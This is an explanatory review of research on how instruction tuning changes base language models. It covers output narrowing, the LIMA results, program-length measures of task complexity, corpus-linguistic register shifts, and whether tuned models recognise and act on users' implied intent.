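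Instruction tuning is only one cause of a lower branching factor. On story writing, supervised tuning lowered the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3%, and preference training lowered it by 20.5%. For the 13B model, preference training had the larger effect, lowering it by 25.6%, compared with 14.9% for supervised tuning. The factor also tends to fall as a response gets longer, in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt consists of random characters. When the researchers replaced the beginning of the context with random tokens, the factor rose sharply and then generally fell again.

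To test whether a few stylistic words could produce the narrowing, Yang and colleagues had the base model Llama-3-70B write answers. Whenever its most probable token had a low probability, the much smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word instead. Most of these words came early in the response, and the branching factor then dropped rapidly. They conclude that a short assistant-style opening, with words such as "Sure", can steer a base model into a narrow range of continuations that it could already produce. On this view, much of the narrowing from tuning comes from the opening.

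The experiment doesn't quite show that the assistant's style is responsible. The small model supplied words where the base model was least certain, and any definite choice of word at those points might have narrowed what followed. One could test this by taking the words at those points from a model trained to write news articles instead. If the factor fell just as far, the drop would be due more to fixing a word at those points than to the assistant's style.

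A lower branching factor can look like greater ability. Yang and colleagues compared Llama-3-70B with its tuned version on science and mathematics questions, giving both worked examples. With settings that favour probable tokens, the base model scored 78.0% and the tuned model 78.5%. With settings that allowed far less probable tokens, the base model fell to 63.5% and the tuned model to 75.9%. A researcher who used only the second settings would find that tuning added 12 points, but most of that lead came from the tuned model's greater consistency under random sampling. This explanation doesn't cover every case, because the smaller Llama-3.1-8B was still 9 points behind its tuned version with the first settings.

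### What a thousand examples achieved

The experiment behind the superficial alignment hypothesis tested how little training data a strong base model needs. Zhou and colleagues tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted the other 50 from a collection of language tasks. (Adding 30 conversations later improved the model's performance in longer exchanges, which is presumably why Hewitt and colleagues count 1,030.)

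Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other assistants. They judged its answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of LLaMA 65B tuned on 52,000 Alpaca examples. In a separate check of 50 LIMA answers, the researchers found that 44 met the requirements of the request and 25 were excellent.

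These were good results for 2023, and the model could not have learned most of the facts in its answers from such a small dataset. But the comparison with GPT-4 includes ties, and people still preferred GPT-4's answer 57% of the time. The judges also compared the answers without a reference solution to check them against. The study shows that a small dataset can be enough to produce answers people like, which leaves room for improvement on problems where the answer people like may not be the correct one.

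### When style stops improving

Raghavendra and colleagues looked for such improvement by tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples for a particular kind of task. They tested mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D roughly as

P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted for each model and task. If b were 5, for example, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The curve has no plateau at a thousand examples, as one would expect if tuning only had to teach a format.

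To separate formatting errors from reasoning errors, the researchers had GPT-4o classify wrong answers from the base model and from copies tuned on 100 examples, 1,000 examples, or the full training set. Formatting errors fell sharply within the first 100 examples and then changed little, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with more data.

Raghavendra and colleagues also point out that, for Llama 3 8B on mathematics, the total number of mistakes correlated more strongly with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) than with formatting errors (r² = 0.93). That difference means little with only four versions of the model, and the continuing fall in reasoning errors is better evidence.

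Training on the task itself also helped more than LIMA on multi-step questions. A copy trained on 1,000 of these questions got 36% right, compared with 21% for a copy trained on LIMA. The language model used as a judge gave a similar result, rating the first copy's answers better 57% of the time and the LIMA copy's better 20% of the time. On grade-school mathematics, as described earlier, the same kind of judge overwhelmingly favored the less accurate model.

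But higher accuracy may only mean that the model applies existing skills better. In a smaller experiment in the same study, the researchers wrote questions about 100 news events from after the base model's knowledge cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, while a copy tuned on older multi-step questions answered 32%. The tuning data contained no news from after the cutoff, so the copy must have made better use of what it already knew, or guessed better.

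A fairer test of whether tuning adds ability would give the base model many attempts at each problem. Problems that the base model never solved but the tuned model did would be the most likely to reflect a new ability.

### Knowledge that tuning removes

Ghosh and colleagues conclude instead that ordinary instruction data adds neither knowledge nor skills. They tuned several base models on general and medical datasets and had experts and GPT-4 assess the answers. Models tuned with LoRA hardly improved when the dataset grew from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000. These models nevertheless gave the most factually correct answers, apparently because they mainly learned how to begin an answer and drew the rest from pretraining.

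Full finetuning changed the models more and made their answers worse. When a fully finetuned model got a detail wrong, the incorrect words often came from training examples on similar subjects. Imitating the long, comprehensive answers in the training data also tended to hurt accuracy, presumably because a model trained to write at length does so even when it has little accurate information to give.

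The results support the superficial alignment hypothesis's claim that useful knowledge comes from pretraining. But they also show that tuning isn't always superficial, because a model that loses knowledge has changed in more than style.

The results of Raghavendra and colleagues conflict less with those of Ghosh and colleagues than they seem to, because the two studies used different training data and tests. Raghavendra and colleagues trained models on the kind of problem they were going to test, such as thousands of grade-school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Ghosh and colleagues trained models on broad collections of requests, then rated the models' open-ended answers, and they say that other kinds of training data may improve a model's capabilities. Together, the studies suggest that a general instruction dataset mostly changes how a model answers, while training on many examples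 of one kind of problem can also make its answers more accurate.

### What the output layer can recover

Researchers can also measure how deep the changes go by restricting where they can happen. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, and a final matrix, the output layer, converts that list into a score for every token. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) froze everything in a base model except this matrix, then trained the matrix to match the chat version's next-token predictions. The earlier layers process the request as before, so only the model's final choice of words can change.

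They compared this model with URIAL and with tuning on LIMA. The table gives recovered shares, calculated from their published scores, with the Llama 2 chat models as the tuned models:

| Intervention | Math, 7B | Math, 13B | TruthfulQA, 7B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URIAL prompt | 6% | 43% | 21% | 56% |
| Tuning on LIMA | 11% | 19% | 24% | 58% |
| New output layer | 53% | 62% | 94% | 67% |

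The new output layer also eliminated toxic and harmful answers on two safety tests, as the full chat models did. Tuning on LIMA made the base models slightly worse on both tests. The chat models had been through preference training, so these shares don't reflect instruction tuning alone.

One of the math problems shows how a change in wording can lead to a better answer. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost" and correctly worked out the cost of each item ($204, $160 and $330), but added them incorrectly and got $894. The chat model wrote much the same steps and reached the correct total, $694.

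Laying out the steps fixed the method but not the final addition. A token comparison counts the change from 8 to 6 as one shifted token, the same as a change from "The" to "Therefore", so the share of shifted tokens is a poor guide to how much ability tuning adds.

Here the 7B model's share of correct answers to math problems rose from 3.7% to 14.0%. If the output layer changes only style, this contradicts the ability account's prediction that a change of style will make replies look better without making them right more often. The chat model got 23.0% right, so almost half of the chat model's gain remains unexplained. Chen and colleagues attribute that part to deeper changes in how the chat model reasons and combines information.

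### Task complexity

Whether such a gap counts against the superficial alignment hypothesis depends on what "superficial" means. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make it a matter of program length. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ, given a model with parameters θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

P is a program that may use the model, and its length is measured in bits. P might contain a prompt, some training examples or a set of adjusted parameters. The superficial alignment hypothesis is then the claim that, with a pretrained model, a short program can achieve many tasks that would otherwise be complex.

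No procedure can find the shortest program in every case, so the researchers tried many programs and recorded the best score at each length. The length excluded standard software libraries but included the Python script, the adjusted parameters and any prompts or training examples, which the researchers compressed using the model itself. The results are upper limits on the length needed for each score, because a shorter, untried program might do as well.

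Some tasks needed only a very short program. One of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on grade-school mathematics, and most of those bits were the script. Without adaptation, none of the base models had scored above 29.6%. Prompts generally gave the best results at the shortest program lengths, training on a few examples at medium lengths, and adjusted parameters at long lengths.

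The researchers also compared Olmo 3 7B at different stages of training. The best IFEval score they could reach from random parameters was 26.6%. (Even nonsense can satisfy some constraints, such as avoiding commas.) From the pretrained model they reached 68.5%, but this took a program of about 2.5 × 10⁷ bits, or 3 megabytes. After post-training, their term for all later tuning and reinforcement learning, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits brought little further gain, because post-training had already put most of the needed adaptation into the model's parameters.

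The post-training data covered both IFEval and grade-school mathematics, so some of the drop in complexity may come from training on those tasks. The programs for the pretrained model also learned from a tuned model, Olmo 3 32B Thinking, whose correct answers were their IFEval training examples.

Some results do not fit the view that post-training is a small final adjustment. Before post-training, SmolLM3 needed a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits to reach its best mathematics score. The program was roughly the size of the entire model at 16 bits per parameter, so it in effect replaced the model. Post-training also raised the best score from 58.4% to 82.8%. This gain could reflect a new ability, training on the test's training set, or a failure to find better programs for the pretrained model.

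Raghavendra and colleagues had inferred from steadily rising accuracy that the hypothesis was at best an oversimplification. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that, under their definition, a short program can be enough for a high score even if the highest score takes much more information. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% on the mathematics test with a program the size of an ordinary image, and much longer programs barely improved on that. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but only if a curve of score against program length replaces the yes-or-no claim. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't propose a length at which adaptation stops being superficial.

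They reply to Chen and colleagues that changing the output layer is a large change and not an especially effective one. When they applied that method to Olmo 3 7B, it produced longer programs and lower accuracy than the alternatives. The output layer of Llama 2 7B has about 131 million entries. At 16 bits each, these take up about 2 × 10⁹ bits, hundreds of thousands of times as much as the shortest successful programs. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a linear layer can extract it. On their definition, the math gains that the output layer missed could still be superficial if a short prompt or a few examples recovered them. URIAL recovered 6% of those gains for Llama 2 7B and 43% for the 13B model, so whether a short program is enough depends heavily on the base model.

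## Measuring the change of register

In the experiments so far, style has meant whatever a prompt, a few rules or a new output layer can supply. Corpus linguists can measure style more directly by counting linguistic features in large collections of text. Their counts show that tuned models write denser, more noun-heavy prose than base models, but not whether this register helps a model answer requests or only accompanies something else that does.

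### Biber's dimensions

The linguist Douglas Biber set out the standard method in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). A program counts dozens of grammatical features in each text and converts the counts to rates per 1,000 words. Factor analysis then finds groups of features whose rates rise and fall together across texts.

Suppose someone writes "My basil keeps dying. What should I do?" These two invented replies give the same advice:

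- Reply A: "I think you're watering it too much. Don't water it again until the soil feels dry, and if that doesn't help, move it somewhere sunnier."
- Reply B: "Wet soil is a common cause of basil deterioration. A reduction in water and relocation to a sunny spot usually help, allowing plants to recover."

| Feature | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Contractions | 3 | 0 |
| "I", "you" and "it" | 5 | 0 |
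| Nouns | 1 | 9 |
| Adjectives before a noun | 0 | 3 |
| Nominalizations (nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "reduction") | 0 | 3 |
| Present participial clauses ("allowing plants to recover") | 0 | 1 |

Each reply has 25 words, so one occurrence equals a rate of 40 per 1,000 words. Real studies use texts of several hundred words, because a single contraction would change the rate too much in a shorter text.

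Contractions and pronouns tend to occur together, especially in conversation, while nouns and adjectives cluster in reports and articles. Biber's first dimension runs between these two poles, which he called involved and informational. A text's position on a dimension is a weighted sum:

score = Σ w · z

For each feature, z is the number of standard deviations by which the text's rate exceeds the average in a reference collection. The weight w reflects how strongly the feature is associated with the dimension, and its sign shows which pole the feature belongs to. If contractions had a weight of 0.8 and nouns −0.9, a text two standard deviations above average on contractions and one below on nouns would score 1.6 + 0.9 = 2.5, towards the involved pole. Reply A would score near that pole and Reply B near the other.

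Biber found six dimensions in 67 features. Besides the first, four measure how narrative a text is, how openly it persuades, how abstract it is, and whether it elaborates information on the spot, as speakers do. The remaining dimension, which Biber called explicit reference, separates texts that spell out what they refer to from those that rely on a shared situation ("over there").

### Base models and their tuned versions

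In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) split the opening of each of 12,000 English texts, from academic articles to film scripts, into two chunks of about 500 words. Models continued the first chunk, and the researchers compared the result with the author's own second chunk on 66 of Biber's features. They tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and 70B, along with GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini, which OpenAI offers only as tuned models.

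The tuned models used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate and nominalizations at 1.5 to 2 times. The Llama base models used both at rates closer to the human ones. Larger models were no closer to human rates than smaller ones, so the difference doesn't seem to come from a lack of skill that scale would fix.

Some differences between model and human writing exist before tuning. All four Llama models, base and tuned, joined clauses with "and" more often than people do and used fewer softening words such as "barely" and "nearly". Comparing only the tuned models with people could have made tuning look like the cause of both differences.

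Reinhart and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell human-written chunks from each model's. A simple linear classifier was right about 75% of the time for the base models and roughly 93% to 98% of the time for the tuned models, which was typical of a more flexible method. The flexible method also did better on the base models, by using combinations of features. So base models also write differently from people, but in subtler ways.

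Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a similar design with contemporary British texts and Biber's dimension scores. Their measure allows for the fact that a human text also changes as it goes on:

shift = (mean difference between the human and model continuations) / (standard error of the difference between the two human halves)

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to people overall, with a shift about as large as the one between the two human halves. Its tuned version failed completely on some texts, which piled up at nearly the same scores whatever the original was like. Across all the models, most continuations moved towards the informational pole, and the most consistent shift was towards explicit reference. This agrees with Reinhart and colleagues' counts, since nominalizations contribute to explicit reference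 in Biber's scheme. (A standard error shrinks as a collection grows, so the measure can rank models but doesn't show how large a shift would seem to a reader.)

The change also depends on genre. When Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's chat mode with its completion mode, scores on the first two dimensions changed mainly in fiction, while press and academic texts stayed relatively stable. This would be expected if tuning shifts all text towards informational prose, because a news report is already closer to it than a romance is. But the completion model had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison is between two tuned models.

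These results are for English. The Czech comparison included no true base model because neither Llama 3.1 nor davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, produced usable text.

### Tuned models and people

Other register studies compare tuned models only with people, so they can show how an assistant writes but not how much of its style came from tuning.

In *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025), Dentella, Huang and colleagues asked ChatGPT-3.5 for essays and encyclopedia entries on the same topics as 50 student essays and 50 Wikipedia articles. Only two of the 50 most frequent words in the human texts were content words ("people" and "other"), compared with 18 in ChatGPT's texts, including "ethical", "challenges" and "impact".

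ChatGPT also varied its writing less than people did between essays and encyclopedia entries. On the main dimension of an analysis of function words such as "the" and "not", the human essays differed clearly from the human entries, but ChatGPT's essays did not differ clearly from its entries. They did when the prompts were worded differently, though still less than the human texts.

Dentella and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT cannot tell what its users intend and need, and has no communicative needs of its own. The counts don't require that explanation, because a model could recognise that someone wants a student essay and still write it in the register that tuning made most likely. Running the same test on a base model, with a student essay's title and byline as the prompt, would show whether the variation was there before tuning.

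Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, object to the continuation design because a 500-word sample already contains the register's grammar, so continuing it mainly tests pretraining. They instead described a situation, such as a conversation between people of given ages and occupations, and the model had to infer the register from it. Seven tuned models wrote conversations, introductions to academic papers, how-to articles, stories and news reports.

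Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares whole collections of texts:

MMD² = (average similarity among human texts) + (average similarity among model texts) − 2 · (average similarity between human and model texts)

The distance is zero only if the two collections have the same distribution of features. A model that always matched the human average would still score badly, because human writing varies. In every register, every model's text was further from human text than two human samples were from each other. Putting up to three human examples in the prompt usually reduced the distance only slightly. The Qwen models came closest to human text in conversation, stories and news, and Apertus 70B came closest in academic and how-to writing.

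Almost everywhere, the models again overused nominalizations and present participial clauses, so the pattern that Reinhart and colleagues found does not come only from asking models to continue a text.

Nieth and colleagues tentatively link how far a model's writing is from human writing to how much instruction tuning the model had. Apertus, with about 4 million tuning examples, was closer to human writing than Llama 3.3, with more than 10 million, in four of the five registers. But the models also differ in pretraining and preference training, so this comparison is weak evidence that the amount of instruction tuning caused the difference.

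Language models also shift people's own writing toward this register. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that, even when asked for minimal edits to people's essays, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%.

### Making the comparison fair

Base and tuned models usually receive different prompts. Reinhart and colleagues gave the base models only the first chunk, but also told the tuned models to match its style and write exactly 500 words. Such an instruction is hard to avoid because tuned models tend to treat a bare text as a task and summarise it or answer its questions, as Milička and colleagues found. But the instruction may also bring out the assistant's register. Nieth and colleagues gave an even stronger cue by starting every reply with "Certainly, here is my answer:". Yang and colleagues' work on probability concentration suggests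 that a short opening like this can narrow what a model writes next.

Researchers can compare a base model with its tuned version by having both score the same existing text instead of writing their own. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) did this with about 80 million words of web pages, books, code and other material. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words that would leave a model as uncertain as it is on average. It rose from 9.9 for Llama 2 7B to 13.9 for its chat version, and from 9.8 to 12.8 for OLMo 2 7B after preference training. The tuned models predicted this text less well overall, although they did better on some features of dialogue and conversation.

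The same approach could measure a change of register directly. A researcher would give each model the question about basil and calculate

change = [log p_tuned(B) − log p_tuned(A)] − [log p_base(B) − log p_base(A)]

where A and B are the two replies. A positive value means that tuning favoured the informational reply. Because both models score the same two texts, the odd word or rare phrase largely cancels out. The replies should have the same number of tokens, since tuning can also change the average penalty per token. It would take many such pairs, on different subjects, to tell a preference for a register from a preference for one particular sentence.

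When models write their own text, sampling temperature can affect the measured register. At temperature 0, a program always picks the most probable token, and at temperature 1 it draws tokens according to the model's probabilities. Milička and colleagues found no systematic effect on register across their models. GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode was an exception, matching human style very well at 1 but ranking second to last at 0. Base models tend to repeat themselves at 0, and grammatical counts from a repeated sentence don't measure register, so temperature 1 is the safer setting for this comparison.

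Models given the same target length still write texts of different lengths. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, Llama 3 70B wrote about 32% more words than people did when continuing podcasts, and its tuned version wrote about 23% fewer than people did when continuing film and television scripts. Counting features per 1,000 words corrects for most of this, but not for features whose frequency changes over the course of a text. Human writing also changes in this way, and the second halves of Milička and colleagues' texts were more informational than the first. Nieth and colleagues therefore cut every text, human or generated, to about 400 tokens.

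Discarding texts can also bias the sample. Reinhart and colleagues dropped a text from the whole comparison if any of the six models refused it or wrote fewer than 100 words, which left 8,290 of the 12,000 texts. If tuned models refuse violent or sexual material more often, the remaining texts contain less of the writing on which base and tuned models differ most.

The largest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised tuning. The tuned Llama models, ChatGPT and the seven models in Nieth and colleagues' study had all gone through preference training. Counting the same features in Olmo 3's checkpoints from before tuning, after supervised tuning and after preference training would show how much each stage contributes to the change of register.

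### Does the register do any of the work?

Suppose supervised tuning turns out to cause the change. The register could still be a by-product of learning to play a helper.

A role can strongly affect register. Milička and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo with a short request to continue each text, and again with the long default prompt that begins "You are ChatGPT". With the same parameters, the long prompt produced texts that were closer to those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to those GPT-3.5 Turbo produced with the short prompt. The long prompt specifies who is speaking, so this result fits the purpose account. But the researchers also had to move the continuation request from before the text to after it, which may explain part of the change.

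The continuation studies, however, provide some evidence that tuning also teaches a register that persists when it is unhelpful. When asked to match a text's style, the tuned Llama models did so less well than their base versions, which had no instruction at all. If tuning taught only a helpful purpose, the tuned models should have used their existing skill at imitation to do what the user asked.

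To find out whether register contributes to good answers, researchers have to change the style of the training responses and keep the content. Li, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, came close to this. They started with human answers from LIMA and had a chat model rewrite them, keeping the meaning. For comparison, the chat model also answered the same requests without seeing the human answers. The researchers filtered the set down to 407 requests, then tuned Llama 3 8B on each version. The table gives GPT-4's average ratings of the training responses and the tuned model's length-controlled win rate against a version of GPT-4:

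| Training responses | Helpfulness | Correctness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers | 3.86 | 4.14 | 1.9% |
| Human answers rewritten by GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 4.00 | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5's own answers | 3.91 | 4.16 | 5.7% |
| Human answers rewritten by Llama 2 13B Chat | 3.75 | 3.89 | 3.8% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat's own answers | 3.29 | 3.48 | 6.2% |

Rewriting nearly doubled the win rate, although the rewritten answers were rated no higher than the originals. This is good evidence that the form of the training responses matters to the judge, which was another language model. The last row suggests that the effect can be large, since the model trained on Llama 2 13B's own answers won the most even though those answers were clearly the worst of the five sets.

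The result was different for programming because the researchers could run the code. Rewriting human answers with GPT-3.5 raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt from 26.6% to 29.8%. Training on Llama 2 13B's own answers, which GPT-4 rated far lower than the human ones, gave 26.4%. A suitable style made good content more useful for training but did not make up for bad content.

Li and colleagues attribute the gains to consistency. Many people wrote the human answers, each in their own way, whereas a single chat model wrote each of the other sets. Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of consistency. The first is in form, such as sentence structure and layout. The second is in how predictable the content is, and it would account for the further gain from the chat models' own answers. If this explanation is right, any uniform style should help, whether or not it sounds like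 an assistant.

The experiment can't confirm that, because the rewriting made the answers both more uniform and more like an assistant's. It may also have made the implied speaker more helpful. The researchers didn't report a score for the untuned model, so we can't calculate what share of the gain from tuning came from style.

A further version of the training set could separate the effect of uniformity from that of register. One chat model would rewrite all the human answers as brief, informal notes like Reply A, keeping the same facts and advice. If a model trained on these notes did as well as one trained on assistant-style rewrites, uniformity would explain the gain, and the assistant's register would be unnecessary. Both models should be scored by checking content, such as by running code or comparing answers with a reference, rather than by a judge's preferences.

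## Testing whether tuning teaches the model to read the user's intent

In most of the requests in the experiments so far, the user says what they want, but people often leave this out in conversation. When someone sitting near an open window says "It's cold in here", they literally say only that the temperature is low, but they imply that they would like the window shut. Linguists call this implied meaning an implicature. A speech act is what a person does by saying something, such as asserting, promising or requesting. "It's cold in here" is an indirect speech act because it has the form of an assertion but works as a request.

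The philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners get from the literal meaning of a remark to the implied one. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) summarises his account in a prompt for language models: listeners assume that speakers are cooperating, and if the literal meaning doesn't fit that assumption, they look for one that does. For example, if someone remarks to a colleague in the same room that it is cold, the colleague already knows that, so the remark probably has another point.

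Such sentences separate intent from command language because they contain no imperative, question or "you". Even the plain statements in the earlier tests, such as "I would like a recipe for tiramisu", named what the user wanted, whereas here the model has to infer it. A model that had learned only to carry out commands would not treat the remark about the cold as a request.

Chatbot users increasingly rely on this kind of inference. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts to ChatGPT from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share of prompts that only implied the requested action rose by 14.9 percentage points. For example, "Here's the song" might imply a request to translate it. But more than half of the prompts continued an existing conversation, so earlier messages may have made the action clear.

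### Yes-or-no implicatures

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models understand indirect answers. In one example, Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan responds "I have to work". The researchers tried both endings, "which means yes" and "which means no", and counted the model correct if it gave the right one a higher probability. They used 600 such exchanges, each in six prompt formats.

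They compared base models with three kinds of tuned model. The first kind had trained on conversations. The second had trained on standard language tasks with one instruction for each dataset, as in the FLAN and T0 collections. The third had trained on data in which every example had its own instruction. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | Tuning | No examples in prompt | Five examples |
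|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | None | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere 52B | None | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| BlenderBot 2.7B | Conversations | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| T0 11B | One instruction per dataset | 55.6% | 47.0% |
| Flan-T5 11B | One instruction per dataset | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere-command 52B | One instruction per example | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| text-davinci-001 | One instruction per example | 72.3% | 74.5% |
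| GPT-4 | One instruction per example | 81.8% | 82.0% |

Guessing gives 50%, and people averaged 86.2%. GPT-4 reached 86.5% when its prompt included worked examples of the reasoning. Ruis and colleagues concluded that pretraining alone had not yet produced this kind of understanding, and that tuning on individually written instructions was important for it. They suspect this tuning helps because its tasks are more varied.

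The best evidence that tuning caused the difference comes from the two Cohere models, which the researchers say differ only in instruction tuning. OpenAI had not published how it trained its models. The tuned Cohere model scored 10.3 points higher than the untuned one with five examples in the prompt, but only 1.7 points higher with none. The examples mainly taught the answer format, since labeling them randomly did not lower the scores of the two tuned models the researchers checked.

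The scoring may also understate how much a base model understands. In an invented example, a base model gives "yes" three times the probability of "no" after Juan says "I have to work", and thirty times after he says "I'd love to". Its probabilities reflect Juan's response, but it still gets the first case wrong because it favours "yes" in general. Tuning could raise its score just by removing that bias.

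### Newer base models

More recent base models do much better on the same task. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the test without examples and got 71.7% for OLMo 2 7B, 75.5% for OLMo 2 32B and 63.8% for the smallest Qwen3 base model (0.6B). The OLMo models roughly match text-davinci-001 without separate instruction tuning.

OLMo 2's mid-training included the FLAN collection, but that alone is unlikely to explain the result, because Flan-T5, which trained on such data, scored only 60.8%. A bigger concern is that the newer models may have trained on some of the exchanges, which come from a dataset that has been public since 2020. Still, the conclusion that pretraining doesn't teach models to resolve implicatures looks out of date.

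In a second test, Yu and colleagues compared versions of six models from different stages of training. They gave each model two replies to the same question and asked what the speaker meant by each and why someone might prefer it. For the question "Are you going to the gym?", for example, one reply admitted to slacking off lately and the other was "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" GPT-4.1 judged the explanations. For five of the six models, the version after supervised tuning beat the base version in 61% to 74% of comparisons, but for OLMo 2 32B, the base version won 57%. After preference training, all six models beat their supervised versions, in 55% to 92% of comparisons.

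These results are better evidence of how well the models explain intent than of how well they recognise it. All the models received the URIAL prompt, which makes the comparison fairer to the base models, but a judge may still prefer the tuned models' more orderly prose. Tuning can also improve answers to explicit questions without improving the underlying ability. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* reports this for OLMo 2.

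### Indirect requests to tuned models

Tuned models still misread people's intent. In *DRInQ* (2026), Arai and Ren tested twelve tuned models, none newer than 2025, on questions whose meaning depends on the situation. For example, a timid guest who asks a host sitting beside an open, drafty window "Don't you feel cold?" is asking the host to close it. On the 400 hardest items, with five options each, the models scored between 45% (GPT-5-Nano) and 67% (o3), compared with 88% for people. Arai and Ren chose these items partly because models and people disagreed on them, so the gap is larger than it would be in ordinary conversation.

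Models sometimes read too much into a remark instead of taking it too literally. When an older sibling offered to carry some of the shopping, one model took the offer to mean that the younger sibling clearly couldn't manage.

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts*, tested twelve models on sentences used directly in one story and indirectly in another. For example, "It's nice outside" answers a question about the weather in one story. In the other, a wife says it to suggest that her husband, who has spent the day on the sofa, go out. Most of the models did significantly worse on the indirect uses. The best, Claude 3 Opus, got 72% of the multiple-choice questions right.

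Choosing the right interpretation from a list is also easier than acting on it. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) rewrote requests to email assistants as hints, needs or observations, and checked that each still asked for the same thing. With the indirect versions, the success of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra at answering questions from an email archive fell by 3.2 points. On two tests of carrying out tasks with software tools, its success fell by 22.4 points from a baseline of 52.7%, and by 10.7 points from 90.7%. The model mostly left out required actions and rarely took wrong ones.

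Formal wording also lowered success on the two tool tests, by 13.9 and 12.2 points, so indirectness isn't the whole explanation. All three studies found problems that remain after tuning, but none tested base models, so they don't show what tuning improved.

### Intent in the activations

To find out where the failure occurs, Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked inside models that receive a message from someone who has made something. Sometimes the sender wants recognition, and sometimes evaluation. The last part of the message is identical in both cases, for example "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Only the sentence before it differs:

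- Recognition: "I don't usually share what I make, but I'm proud of this one."
- Evaluation: "Be blunt, I'd rather hear the flaws now than after I publish."

Kwon combined 60 objects with eight wordings of each intent and fitted a linear probe to the activations just before the model would reply. Kwon trained the probe on seven pairs of wordings and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that only counted words scored 48%, no better than guessing. In the 36-layer Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the probe scored 74% at layer 6, 94% at layer 18 and 100% at layer 24. It also reached 100% at the best layer of each of the other five tuned models (two larger Qwen2.5 models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3.5-mini).

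The base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B both scored 99%. Kwon concludes that models learn to represent this intent in pretraining. He takes the result as support for Andreas's conjecture that a text predictor comes to represent the agent behind the text.

"Be blunt" is a command, so the probe might have detected only whether the message contained a command. When Kwon put a command into both versions of the message ("please just celebrate this with me"), the probe's peak accuracy was still 96% to 100% on the four models tested. In a harder test, the sender stated no preference and only mentioned that the object was a birthday present or would go into a portfolio. The probe scored 87% to 95%, but word counts alone now reached 65%.

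A message about a birthday present is also warmer than one about a portfolio. When Kwon trained the probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, it scored 83% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 63% on Llama 3.1 8B. The probe therefore relies partly on information specific to the situation.

### Three models that don't act on it

Although the probe worked equally well on all six tuned models, their replies differed. Kwon measured how often a model respected a wish for recognition by not offering feedback, both normally and when steered towards recognition:

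| Model | Normal | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three often offered help that nobody had asked for. Stating in the prompt what the sender wanted raised Qwen2.5-3B's score to 93%, about as much as steering did. A vaguer instruction to consider what the sender was looking for lowered the score to 45%, apparently because it encouraged the model to help.

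In Qwen2.5-3B, the probe was already perfect at layer 24, but steering there had almost no effect. Steering at layer 28 raised the score to 100%. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe also succeeded before steering did, but at earlier layers. The probe reached 99% by layer 10, and steering had a clear effect from layer 14. Kwon notes that probes often succeed at earlier layers than steering does, even for features that a model does act on, so this gap does not by itself show that the model recognises the intent and then fails to use it.

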